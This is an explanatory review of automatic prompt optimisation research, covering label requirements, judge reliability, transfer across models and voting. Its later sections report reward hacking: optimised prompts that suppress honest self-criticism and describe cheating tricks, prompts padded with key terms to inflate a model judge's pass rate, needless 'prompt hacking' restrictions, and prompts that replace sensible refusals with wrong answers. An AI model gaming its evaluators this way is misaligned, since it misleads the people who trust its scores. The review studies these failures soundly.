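In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used only 200 training and 300 development examples to optimise instructions and demonstrations together, which they consider a realistic and economical amount for a company. They optimised prompts separately for five models from 2024. The ranking of the models changed considerably, and some scores fell. The rankings before and after instruction optimisation had an average correlation of 0.23 across eight datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0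 means no relation. They ran each optimisation only once, so part of the change in ranking may be noise. But a team choosing between models can reuse the same labels for each of them, so a separate prompt for every model needs no extra annotation.

### Optimised instructions and optimised examples

GEPA changes only the instructions, while MIPROv2 also adds demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues see GEPA's lead as a sign that optimising instructions now works better than optimising examples. They contrast this with a 2024 finding by Wan and colleagues that optimising examples often worked better, and that optimised instructions helped mainly when they contained something resembling examples. They attribute the difference to newer models being better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes.

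Their own results support a narrower conclusion. When they ran MIPROv2 without demonstrations, its average fell from 58.7% to 57.1%, so examples still helped slightly on average. The effect varied greatly by task, with demonstrations adding 20 points on HotpotQA and taking away 8.5 on PUPA. GEPA's advantage seems to come from a better way of writing instructions. Nobody added demonstrations to GEPA's finished prompts, so the combination might do better still.

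GEPA's instructions also contain information from the labelled examples. The model that revises the prompt is instructed to include any specialised facts about the task that it finds in those examples. One finished prompt for HotpotQA instructs the system to look for the wider region when a document covers only a small parish, with a search for the population of Madeira as an example. The practical advantage is that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

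### Why choosing a prompt takes labels

An optimiser can only keep the best prompt if it can tell which one is best. Suppose a prompt has true accuracy $p$ and measured accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $N$ labelled development examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$P\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

With $K$ prompts, the chance that at least one score is this far off is at most $K$ times as large. Setting $2Ke^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

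$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all $K$ scores are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values. The table shows $\varepsilon$ in percentage points for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Prompts compared | 30 labels | 100 labels | 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| 50 | 36 | 19 | 11 |
| 500 | 41 | 22 | 13 |

Increasing the number of prompts, $K$, makes the scores only slightly less reliable, because $K$ is inside a logarithm. The number of labels matters much more. With 50 prompts, going from 300 labels to 30 raises the possible error from 11 points to 36.

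These are worst cases, and typical errors are smaller. Two prompts usually agree on most examples, so the difference between their scores varies less than either score does. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) use this in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* to estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two prompts on a single example, the best of $K$ equally good prompts will appear to gain about

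$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

In one GEPA run on HotpotQA, with nine prompts and 100 development examples, the estimated gain from luck was 3.8 points, whereas the worst-case formula gives 17. The chosen prompt gained only 1.3 points on the development set and scored slightly below the starting prompt on new questions. In a run on maths problems, the gain was 6.0 points, of which luck would explain about 3.4, and the improvement persisted on new problems. Giummarra and colleagues offer the estimate as a rough guide, not as a test of whether to accept a prompt.

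The worst-case formula also assumes that someone wrote all the prompts before seeing any scores. GEPA breaks this assumption because it uses development scores to decide which prompts to revise next. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) avoids the assumption by using a language model to give every possible prompt a probability $P$ in advance. Its bound uses $-\ln P$ in place of $\ln K$, and $-\ln P$ is small for short, natural prompts. For "Is this hate speech?" it was 17.4, which equals $\ln K$ for a search over about 36 million prompts.

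They tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on classifying online comments, using 150 to 300 labelled examples. When the optimiser minimised the bound instead of the training error, it chose that short question. The bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 46.8%, which is close to useless for a yes-or-no question, though earlier bounds of this kind for so little data exceeded 100%. The actual error rate on new comments was 11.2%. Optimising for accuracy alone produced a long question about hatred towards specific groups, which had a lower training error (8.7% compared with 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%), although the difference in test error could be due to chance.

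Labels kept out of the search give a much stronger guarantee. For a single finished prompt and 160 fresh examples, the formula with $K = 1$ puts the true error within 10 points of the measured error at 90% confidence. But those labels can't help improve the prompt.

### Gains that don't carry over to new questions

In one small experiment, GEPA produced prompts that scored far below the one it started with. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) re-implemented GEPA and tested it on hard arithmetic problems with GPT-4o-mini, using 30 problems for training and 50 for testing. The starting prompt scored 62.4%, while GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting: with so few training problems, a cluster of similar mistakes can dominate the revisions and push the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A fixed prompt with instructions for working through maths problems scored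 70.0% without using any labels.

Overfitting may not be the whole explanation. Singh also reports that the starting prompt scored about 33% on the training problems but 62.4% on the test problems. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty or in how the program scored them. If the scoring differed, that could explain part of GEPA's apparent collapse. On a set of logic puzzles with the same number of examples, GEPA's prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the starting prompt. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA improved accuracy on AIME with only 45 feedback examples and 45 development examples. Singh's experiment is a good reason to test an optimised prompt on fresh questions, but it is weak evidence that GEPA usually fails with 30 labels.

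Giummarra and colleagues ran the official version of GEPA on two recent reasoning models, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the prompt revisions. Each task had 150 training examples and 100 development examples. On 250 problems from MATH, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. Both gains are too large to be due to chance. Prompts written by an experienced person raised the scores by 2.0 and 4.0 points, respectively.

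Much of what GEPA learned for DeepSeek was how to present an answer. Its prompt included instructions to output only the boxed result, give exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice answers in a particular way. The share of responses with a readable boxed answer rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, which could account for more than half of the gain. Labels are a good way to discover these conventions of the test, but a person who already knew them could have written them down quickly.

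On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. DeepSeek's score went from 81.5% to 80.9%, and for Qwen the search returned the starting prompt unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues reported a 31-point gain on the same dataset, but their system started at 38% and had to find the right documents. Here the prompt already included those documents, and a one-line instruction was enough. The hand-written prompts lowered both models' scores by more than 2 points.

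The same experiments show how misleading a development set can be. SkillOpt, another optimiser, edits a document of advice that goes in front of the prompt. For Qwen on HotpotQA, it accepted one edit out of 20, which raised the development score from 62.0% to 77.6%. But on 500 new questions, the score was 3.2 points lower than with the starting prompt. For DeepSeek, the accepted edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers, and the longer answers lowered the score by 6.2 points.

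### Requirements that the score leaves out

An optimiser improves whatever its score measures, but a prompt usually has other requirements, such as a certain output format, citations, or an admission when the documents don't contain the answer. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) examined what happens to these other requirements. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and checked every requirement with simple programs. They tested three optimisers on prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5: GEPA, MIPROv2 restricted to instructions, and TextGrad, which revises a prompt using a model's written criticism. Each optimiser had 100 training and 150 development examples per task.

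By the study's own criteria, all three optimisers did damage. On HotpotQA, the share of responses that broke the citation rules rose by 10.7 to 41.6 points, while the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points. A later analysis, not part of the original plan, traced nearly all the damage to the experiment's limit of 200 tokens per response. The prompt asked for the answer in JSON, a structured text format, and nothing else, but the optimised prompts led the model to reason before writing the JSON. Many responses were therefore cut off before reaching the answer, and the checking rule counted each of those as breaking every requirement. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same prompts did not cause this damage.

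| HotpotQA result (%) | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 200 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exactly correct | 1,024 | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| No JSON in the response | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| No JSON in the response | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning before the JSON | 1,024 | 2.7 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 25.7 |

The last row is still a problem for software that expects pure JSON, but the starting prompt had broken the format rule even more often. At the lower limit, it did so in 90.4% of responses, mostly by putting code-formatting marks around the JSON, while the optimised prompts produced pure JSON in 19.2 to 63.6% of responses. The key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases, so the optimisers hadn't deleted the rule, but the model now broke it by including reasoning. A program can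 easily strip formatting marks, whereas reasoning makes the response longer and can leave no room for the answer.

Checking a format takes no labels, so one fix is to include the check in the score. Han and Kim did this by giving a score of zero to any response that broke a requirement. With GEPA, the share of responses in pure JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but the share of exact answers fell by 6 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time on the two question-answering tasks, perhaps because that prompt broke the format rule so often that it scored almost zero.

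They also tried rejecting any finished prompt that broke more requirements than the original. On HotpotQA this rule rejected every optimised prompt, and in three runs even the original prompt failed when retested, because one or two responses had changed. A development set of 150 to 200 examples is too small for such a strict rule.

The study covers one model and small searches of at most 500 runs each. The optimisers did little or no damage on its other two tasks. In one, results on the unscored requirements improved slightly, and in the other, the optimisers had almost nothing to improve.

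### Facts that the query leaves out

No instruction can make up for a fact missing from the problem. For example, a word problem might require the total cost of twelve pens without giving the price of each. The labelled answer might be 8 dollars, but an optimiser could be given hundreds of similar problems without learning the price of these pens.

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) measured this in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, using questions with details removed. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy in per cent.

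| Questions | Incomplete | With MIPROv2 | With GEPA | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice maths | 24.8 | 45.5 | 42.6 | 94.1 |
| Maths word problems | 1.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 96.4 |
| Medical questions | 87.7 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 98.6 |
| Programming tasks | 33.9 | 37.8 | 34.1 | 77.0 |

Only the multiple-choice score rose much, and guessing probably explains most of the gain. The model declined to answer 57.4% of these questions before optimisation, 4.9% after MIPROv2 and none after GEPA. On the word problems, GEPA cut refusals from 94.6% to 15.8% while accuracy stayed at about 1%, so the model replaced sensible refusals with wrong answers. Refusals were scored as mistakes, so the optimisers reduced them like any other mistake. Qwen3 32B showed much the same pattern.

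Labels can still help identify the kind of information users tend to leave out. Richter and colleagues used GEPA to write guidelines for the user instead of instructions for the model. Under the guidelines for programming tasks, users should state whether a function changes its input and whether the order of the results matters. A model playing the user then rewrote each incomplete question to follow the guidelines, and accuracy on the word problems rose to 90.6%.

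That figure reflects the benefit of complete questions more than the gain real users would see, because the simulated user worked from the reference answer, with safeguards against copying it, and no real people took part. The guidelines also helped when the answering model used them as a checklist for asking questions. After ten turns of conversation, accuracy was about 14 points higher on the word problems and 33 points higher on the programming tasks. In both cases, someone who knows the missing fact has to supply it.

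### Learning one expert's judgement

Optimisers can learn the most from labels that record judgements a model could not guess. Social scientists often sort texts using a codebook, a guide that defines each category, but two trained people can interpret the same codebook differently. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) built *CALICO*, a tool that turns a codebook into a prompt and improves that prompt using an expert's labels. They tested it on conversations with companion chatbots, in which two experts had judged how much users disclosed about themselves.

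Each judgement had between 124 and 330 labelled messages per expert. The optimiser learned from 15% of them, used 42% to choose between prompts, and left 43% for the final test. In the largest set, it learned from about 50 messages and used about 139, nearly three times as many, to choose between prompts. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the first expert, in per cent. ReflectAgent is CALICO's own optimiser, which records what it learns in a list of rules that experts can read and edit.

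| Judgement | Codebook only | OPRO | GEPA | MIPROv2 | ReflectAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of disclosure | 68.1 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 |
| Whether it is a confession | 52.6 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
| Depth | 61.0 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Intimacy | 52.2 | 62.3 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Average | 58.5 | 61.5 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 71.5 |

OPRO, which uses only scores, gained 3 points on average, and the others gained 13 to 15. GEPA did as well without demonstrations as MIPROv2, which could use them. The gains were uneven. For the second expert, ReflectAgent raised the average by 7.4 points, but agreement on confessions barely changed.

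Stronger models needed the labels just as much, evidently because they can't predict from the codebook alone how a particular person applies it. On intimacy, with only the codebook, GPT-5.5 agreed with the first expert 45.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 38.4%, both lower than GPT-5.4-mini. ReflectAgent raised agreement to 78.3% and 73.0%.

The two experts agreed on only 34.8% of the intimacy labels, and the optimised prompts reproduced that disagreement. A prompt that ReflectAgent tuned to the first expert matched that expert's labels 75.2% of the time and the second expert's 41.0%. A prompt tuned to the second expert matched that expert's labels 71.4% of the time and the first expert's 51.4%. These figures come from only 35 shared messages in each of three splits, but the gaps are wide. A research team has to decide which expert's reading of the codebook to follow before optimising a prompt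 on such labels.

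## Prompt optimisers that replace labels with a model's judgement

A team with only unlabelled inputs, such as last month's customer messages, can't measure a prompt's accuracy. It can compare two prompts by running both on the same messages and asking a judge model which reply in each pair is better. The prompt whose replies are chosen more often is presumably better, so a search can use the judge's choices in place of labelled answers.

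### Which two prompts to compare next

Each comparison of two prompts requires a call to the judge, and 50 prompts form 1,225 pairs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of pairs as a dueling-bandit problem, in which a gambler pays for every pull while looking for the best of several slot machines, but learns only which of two machines did better. Here the machines are prompts, and the method, PDO, looks for the Copeland winner, which is the prompt that beats the largest number of other prompts in more than half of their head-to-head comparisons.

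PDO picks pairs by Double Thompson Sampling. If prompt $i$ has won $W_{ij}$ of its $N_{ij}$ comparisons with prompt $j$ by round $t$, its true win rate plausibly lies in the range

$$\frac{W_{ij}}{N_{ij}} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{N_{ij}}}$$

Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.2. Suppose there are three prompts and each round compares one pair on 25 inputs. After seven rounds, the record might look like this.

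| Pair | Wins and losses | Win rate | Plausible range in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 42–33 | 56% | 38–74% |
| A against C | 40–10 | 80% | 58–100% |
| B against C | 29–21 | 58% | 36–80% |

1. PDO counts how many opponents each prompt could still beat, judging by the top of its range. A could beat both others. So could B, whose range against A is 26–62%. C could beat only B, because its range against A ends at 42%. A and B stay in contention.
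2. To choose between them, PDO draws a random win rate for each of their match-ups from a Beta distribution, which makes values near the observed rate most likely. If the draws put A ahead of both opponents and B ahead of only C, A is the first prompt.
3. A's opponent has to be one that A hasn't clearly beaten. The range against C starts at 58%, so only B qualifies, and round 8 compares A with B.

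The random draws give uncertain prompts an occasional chance, while clear losers like C stop using up comparisons.

This finds the best prompt in the pool, but the pool may not contain a good one. On BIG-Bench Hard, PDO started with 20 prompts and ran for 30 rounds of 25 comparisons each. After rounds 10 and 20, it dropped the ten weakest prompts, and a model wrote ten new ones by varying the top three. These mutations significantly raised accuracy on 8 of 16 tasks. They can include worked examples, so a search over instructions can also generate demonstrations. One prompt for Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, contained two solved puzzles and reached 100% accuracy.

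### Gains on older and newer models

Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to write the prompts, answer the questions and judge the answers. PDO had the highest accuracy of five label-free approaches on 13 of the 16 tasks. It scored 94.2% on Web of Lies, compared with 76.6% without an instruction, and 64.1% on tracking seven objects as people swap them, compared with 49.9%. Many other gains were within the variation between runs, and on two tasks PDO did worse than no instruction.

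On MS MARCO, a set of real search questions with answers written by people, PDO's leading prompts after 15 rounds averaged 4.11 to 4.61 out of 5 on four types of question. Choosing the pairs at random lowered the scores by only 0.04 to 0.13, so most of the quality came from having a reasonable pool of prompts and comparing them, however the pairs were chosen.

In *UPA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran PDO on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as both task model and judge. Their method, UPA, arranges successive prompt revisions in a tree and shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, because judges tend to favour whichever comes first. SPO, an earlier label-free method, compares the current prompt with one revision at a time and discards the loser. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

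| Answering model | No instruction | "Think step by step" | OPRO (uses labels) | SPO | PDO | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.6 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

On GPT-4o-mini, the label-free methods did about as well as OPRO or better. On the two stronger models, PDO's advantage over a plain request to reason was at most half a point. The prompts had been optimised for GPT-4o-mini, so a search run on GPT-5 might find better ones, but with accuracy already at 90% there is less room for improvement.

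These experiments used no labels in the search but still used them in the evaluation. The accuracy figures come from benchmarks with known answers, and the MS MARCO scores compare each response with a human-written one. A team without labels could run the same search but could not compute these scores for the resulting prompt.

### When the judge is wrong

When two prompts give different answers to a question, the judge has to work out which is right, and this can be as hard as answering the question itself. On such questions, the Llama judge picked the right answer 89% of the time for object tracking and 85% for Web of Lies, but only 59% for naming a shape from a list of drawing commands, where guessing would give 50%.

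A little algebra shows how much this weakens the signal. Take the questions that exactly one of two prompts answers correctly, and let $s$ be the share of them that prompt A gets right. If the judge picks the right answer with probability $a$, A's expected win rate on these questions is

$$sa + (1-s)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose A is clearly better, with $s = 0.75$. A perfect judge would give A 75% of the wins, while a judge with $a = 0.59$ would give it 54.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 87% of the time on the shapes task, and that accuracy would give A 68.5%. Detecting A's lead at 54.5% takes about 19 times as many comparisons as detecting it at 68.5% with the same confidence.

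Wu and colleagues gave PDO 20 fixed prompts for the shapes task and tracked the true rank of its top-ranked prompt. PDO found the best prompt by round 4 with a perfect judge, but with Llama as the judge, its top choice stayed around sixth to eighth. In the main experiment, PDO scored 59.8% on this task, while choosing from the same candidates by accuracy on labelled questions gave 71.2%. On most other tasks, using labels for the final choice added less than 4 points. Replacing Llama with Claude as the judge also helped, and a team needs the more expensive judge only during the search.

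When both prompts give the same answer, PDO's judge compares their reasoning instead, which is less reliable. Wu and colleagues tried giving these comparisons less weight, counting a win as 0.7 for the winner and 0.3 for the loser instead of 1 and 0. The search then generally found good prompts sooner.

More comparisons can overcome the judge's random mistakes, but not its consistent ones. If one prompt produces a wrong answer that the judge rates as correct, $a$ falls below one half on those questions, and further comparisons make the wrong choice more likely. This is most likely to happen when the same model answers and judges, or when the right answer depends on information that neither model has, such as whether a bank files disputed fees under "charges" or "complaints".

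On MS MARCO, the Llama model that guided the search also gave the final scores, so PDO might just have found prompts whose answers suit Llama's biases as a scorer. To test this, Wu and colleagues had four other models rescore answers from ten PDO prompts and ten SPO prompts on one type of question. PDO led by 0.18 points with Llama's scores and by 0.09 to 0.20 with the others, so a bias specific to Llama doesn't explain the lead. Ten students also compared 20 pairs of answers that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87% of them preferred the higher-scored answer. Both checks are small, and models from different companies can still share a bias, for instance towards longer answers.

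### Written criteria in place of labels

PDO uses only the judge's decision about which prompt wins, while *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) also uses the judge's reasons. The user supplies a starting prompt and criteria for a good output. In each of 15 rounds, the task model answers the same inputs with two prompts from the pool. The judge sees the outputs and the criteria but not the prompts, picks the better set of outputs and explains what was wrong with the other. A model then rewrites the losing prompt to fix those faults, and the new version is added to the pool.

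The PrefPO experiments used nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with GPT-4o answering and GPT-5 judging and rewriting. In one version, the judge also saw the correct answers to 50 training questions. The few-shot column gives results for a prompt with three hand-written worked solutions. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | PrefPO without labels | PrefPO with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
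| Counting objects | 74.8 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| Film recommendations | 73.2 | 89.6 | 77.4 | 85.9 |
| Judging causes | 72.2 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| Naming shapes | 64.4 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 91.5 |
| Unclear pronouns | 54.8 | 85.6 | 67.7 | 81.8 |
| Logical deduction | 68.8 | 80.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Plausible sports claims | 77.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Formal fallacies | 87.2 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| Translation errors | 68.8 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 73.5 |
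| Average | 71.3 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 87.5 |

With labels, PrefPO did about as well on average as GEPA (87.0%) and MIPROv2 (87.3%). Without labels, it came close to its labelled scores on six tasks and fell 8 to 14 points behind on the other three. Those three include film recommendations and unclear pronouns, where the right answer depends partly on the test makers' conventions. On both of these tasks, three worked solutions beat label-free PrefPO by a wide margin, and over all nine tasks label-free PrefPO was only one point ahead. Writing three solutions by hand would have taken less than 20 minutes, at the six minutes each assumed earlier.

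The label-free runs also seem to have used labels at the last step. Singhal and colleagues state that they chose the final prompt for these tasks by its accuracy on a development set, which had about 100 questions for most tasks. This matters most for the pronoun task, where GPT-5 picked the better prompt only 42 to 54% of the time without labels, and the average revision lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The final prompt still beat the zero-shot score by 13 points, probably because it was chosen using labels or because one of the starting prompts already told the model to think step by step.

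Label-free judging works better when the criteria state everything that the score measures. IFEval-Hard is a set of 148 writing requests with checkable conditions that GPT-4o sometimes breaks, such as a word limit or a banned letter. PrefPO rewrote each request separately, and the judge identified the better version 82% of the time. GPT-4o then met every condition in all 20 runs for 82.4% of the requests, compared with 84.5% for the TextGrad optimiser. Nobody had to label an answer, but someone had to write a program to check the conditions, and Singhal and colleagues used it both to choose the final prompts and to score them.

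For some tasks, prompts can be scored without labels or a judge's opinion. Hong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Fine-Grained Image Zero-shot Classification with Multimodal LLMs*, wanted a prompt that makes a model describe the features that separate similar species, such as three kinds of cuckoo. The model describes each unlabelled photo, then picks which of two descriptions belongs to a given photo. The program can check the answer because it recorded which photo each description came from. Prompts that scored well on this matching test raised accuracy by an average of 13% over ordinary zero-shot classification with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL-72B. They also beat prompts from SPO, which used GPT-4o to judge which description was better. A description could in principle pass the matching test by mentioning background details such as a branch, so the method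 still needs a labelled check on each new kind of image.

### Prompt hacking and overlong prompts

An optimiser can satisfy written criteria by restricting the output more than the user asked. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. In one case, the user wanted at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. In another, the user wanted a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with "Is there anything else I can help with?" as the last line. TextGrad turned this into 4,002 characters of rules, which banned apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters throughout the poem. PrefPO's version had 350 characters and passed just as often.

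To measure how common this is, they had GPT-4.1 compare each prompt with its criteria three times and took the majority verdict. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had touched, so the difference between the methods is more informative than either rate. No person checked the verdicts. The rates count needless restrictions, not bad outputs. For example, GPT-4.1 could flag a prompt that sets a 250-word limit when the criteria allow 300, though a person might sensibly leave the same margin.

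Prompt length is easier to measure. Long prompts cost more on every query and are harder for a person to check or repair. On IFEval-Hard, TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals and PrefPO's 4.7 times. Telling PrefPO to make only minimal changes cut its average to 2.2 times and the rate of hacking to 31%, but the share of requests that passed all 20 runs fell from 82.4% to 75.7%.

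When a prompt is optimised against a model's judgement, its score may rise without any real improvement. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that finds faults in contract clauses and explains them. A model judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer and gave great weight to certain key terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding faults. This is a single incident on a small test set, but it shows that human reference answers offer little protection against this problem when a model decides whether an output matches them.

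### What people still supply

Someone has to write the judge's criteria, which can include facts the judge couldn't guess. For example, one sentence can tell the judge that disputed fees belong under "charges", which it would otherwise have had to learn from labelled examples. Someone also has to collect inputs that resemble future queries. PDO's searches on BIG-Bench Hard used half of each task's questions, or about 125 for most tasks. If the collected inputs leave out a type of message that users often send, the comparisons won't show how a prompt handles it.

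The last step is to check the winning prompt, and reading it is a good start. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately exploitable scores. In one, Qwen3-30B-A3B had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and list possible faults in its answer. The judge read that list, so honest self-criticism lowered the score. GEPA found prompts that discouraged criticism, and prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain words. When another model deleted those passages, cheating fell and true quality rose. A person would find it harder to spot a trick in an ordinary prompt, because most of these runs explicitly asked the optimiser to look for exploits, and the model that made the deletions knew which trick to remove.

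Labels are needed to tell whether the new prompt is more accurate than the old one, because reading alone won't show it. Only the questions on which the two prompts give different answers need labelling, since on the rest they are both right or both wrong. If the prompts disagree on 30 of 200 messages, labelling those 30 is enough to calculate the exact difference in accuracy on all 200.

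## Using several models together

Most of the methods described so far can run on a single model. When several are available, a strong model can write demonstrations for a weak one, and a team can optimise a prompt on a cheap model before using it on an expensive one. A program can also combine several models' answers to the same question, sometimes after the models have discussed it. These methods all take computation, and only some of them reduce the need for human labels.

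### Worked solutions from another model

Chung and colleagues tested weaker models on maths problems, using example solutions written by the weaker model itself, written by a stronger model or taken from the dataset. The stronger model was Qwen3-14B for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five random orders.

| Model and task | Examples | Its own solutions | Stronger model's | Dataset's |
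|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.6 | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| | 32 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 85.2 |
| | 64 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| | 128 | 88.5 | 81.2 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 16 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 23.6 |
| | 32 | 35.9 | 34.3 | 22.2 |
| | 64 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 26.0 |
| | 90 | 36.1 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Llama never did better with the stronger model's solutions than with its own, even though all of its own solutions in this test ended in wrong answers. Qwen3-8B did better with the stronger model's solutions at 16 and 32 examples and with its own at 64 and 128. Chung and colleagues conclude that weaker models do best with their own solutions, though the table fully supports this only for Llama. They argue that a model can more easily follow reasoning close to what it would write itself.

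They also conclude that this advantage over the dataset's solutions shrinks as models get stronger, but it did not shrink when they repeated the experiment with new examples. Qwen3-14B's own solutions beat the dataset's by 3.7 points on average, compared with 1.8 points for Qwen3-8B.

The saving in labels comes from having any model write the solutions. Qwen3-8B's solutions were its unchecked first attempts, so people had to supply only the questions. A second model can't reduce that work further. The tests also have no zero-shot score, and Cheng and colleagues found that solutions from stronger models only occasionally beat a plain request to reason.

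### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

GEPA, the optimiser that revises prompts by having a model read failed cases, can take thousands of runs. Agrawal and colleagues did the whole search on Qwen3 8B, then used the prompts unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 when GEPA optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. MIPROv2 gained only 5.6 points, even when run on GPT-4.1 Mini.

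The share of the gain that carried over varied by task. On HotpotQA, the transferred prompts kept 27.7 points of the 31.0-point gain, and on HoVer they beat the directly optimised ones by 3 points. They kept only 3.3 of 10.0 points on one set of maths problems and 1.1 of 5.9 on the other. This may be because advice on searching for missing documents suits most models, while maths prompts mainly correct one model's mistakes.

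Searching for a prompt on a model that needs less computation and reusing it on another saves computation, but the search still needs labelled examples, which the same team could use again on the new model. A team that receives the finished prompt without those examples would need fewer labels, but would still need some to check that the prompt works. The experiment tested only one pair of models, in one direction.

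### The arithmetic of voting

When several models answer the same question, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote. Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three models are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote raises accuracy to 78.4% without any labels. If they always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%. If they behave like one model on half the questions and independently on the rest, accuracy is 74.2%.

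More voters can't make up for shared mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* analyses this with a hidden score for each model on each question, part of which is common to all the models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the accuracy that a vote approaches as the number of models grows:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is each model's accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their hidden scores, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 77.1%, so an unlimited number of these models would do slightly worse than three independent ones.

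Language models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because of shared mistakes and partly because it counted weak models equally with the best one. A team without labels can't tell which model is best, though, so a vote can still be a reasonable choice.

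Choosing different models to combine helps a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but on GSM8K the difference was only 0.2 per 100 questions. The largest difference was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam. The diverse groups also gave slightly fewer correct answers on that benchmark because they failed to reach a majority more often.

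### Weighing votes without labels

A single model can also supply several votes if it answers with different prompts. Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, combined several imperfect prompts instead of searching for one good one. Their method, AMA, has four steps:

1. The model turns the input into a question, guided by general examples of how to do this. For the claim "John went to the park", it might write "Did John go to the park?"
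2. A second prompt has the model answer that question from the accompanying text.
3. The program repeats both steps with different examples in the prompts, which gives several votes on each input.
4. A procedure called weak supervision combines the votes, giving more weight to the prompts it estimates to be more accurate.

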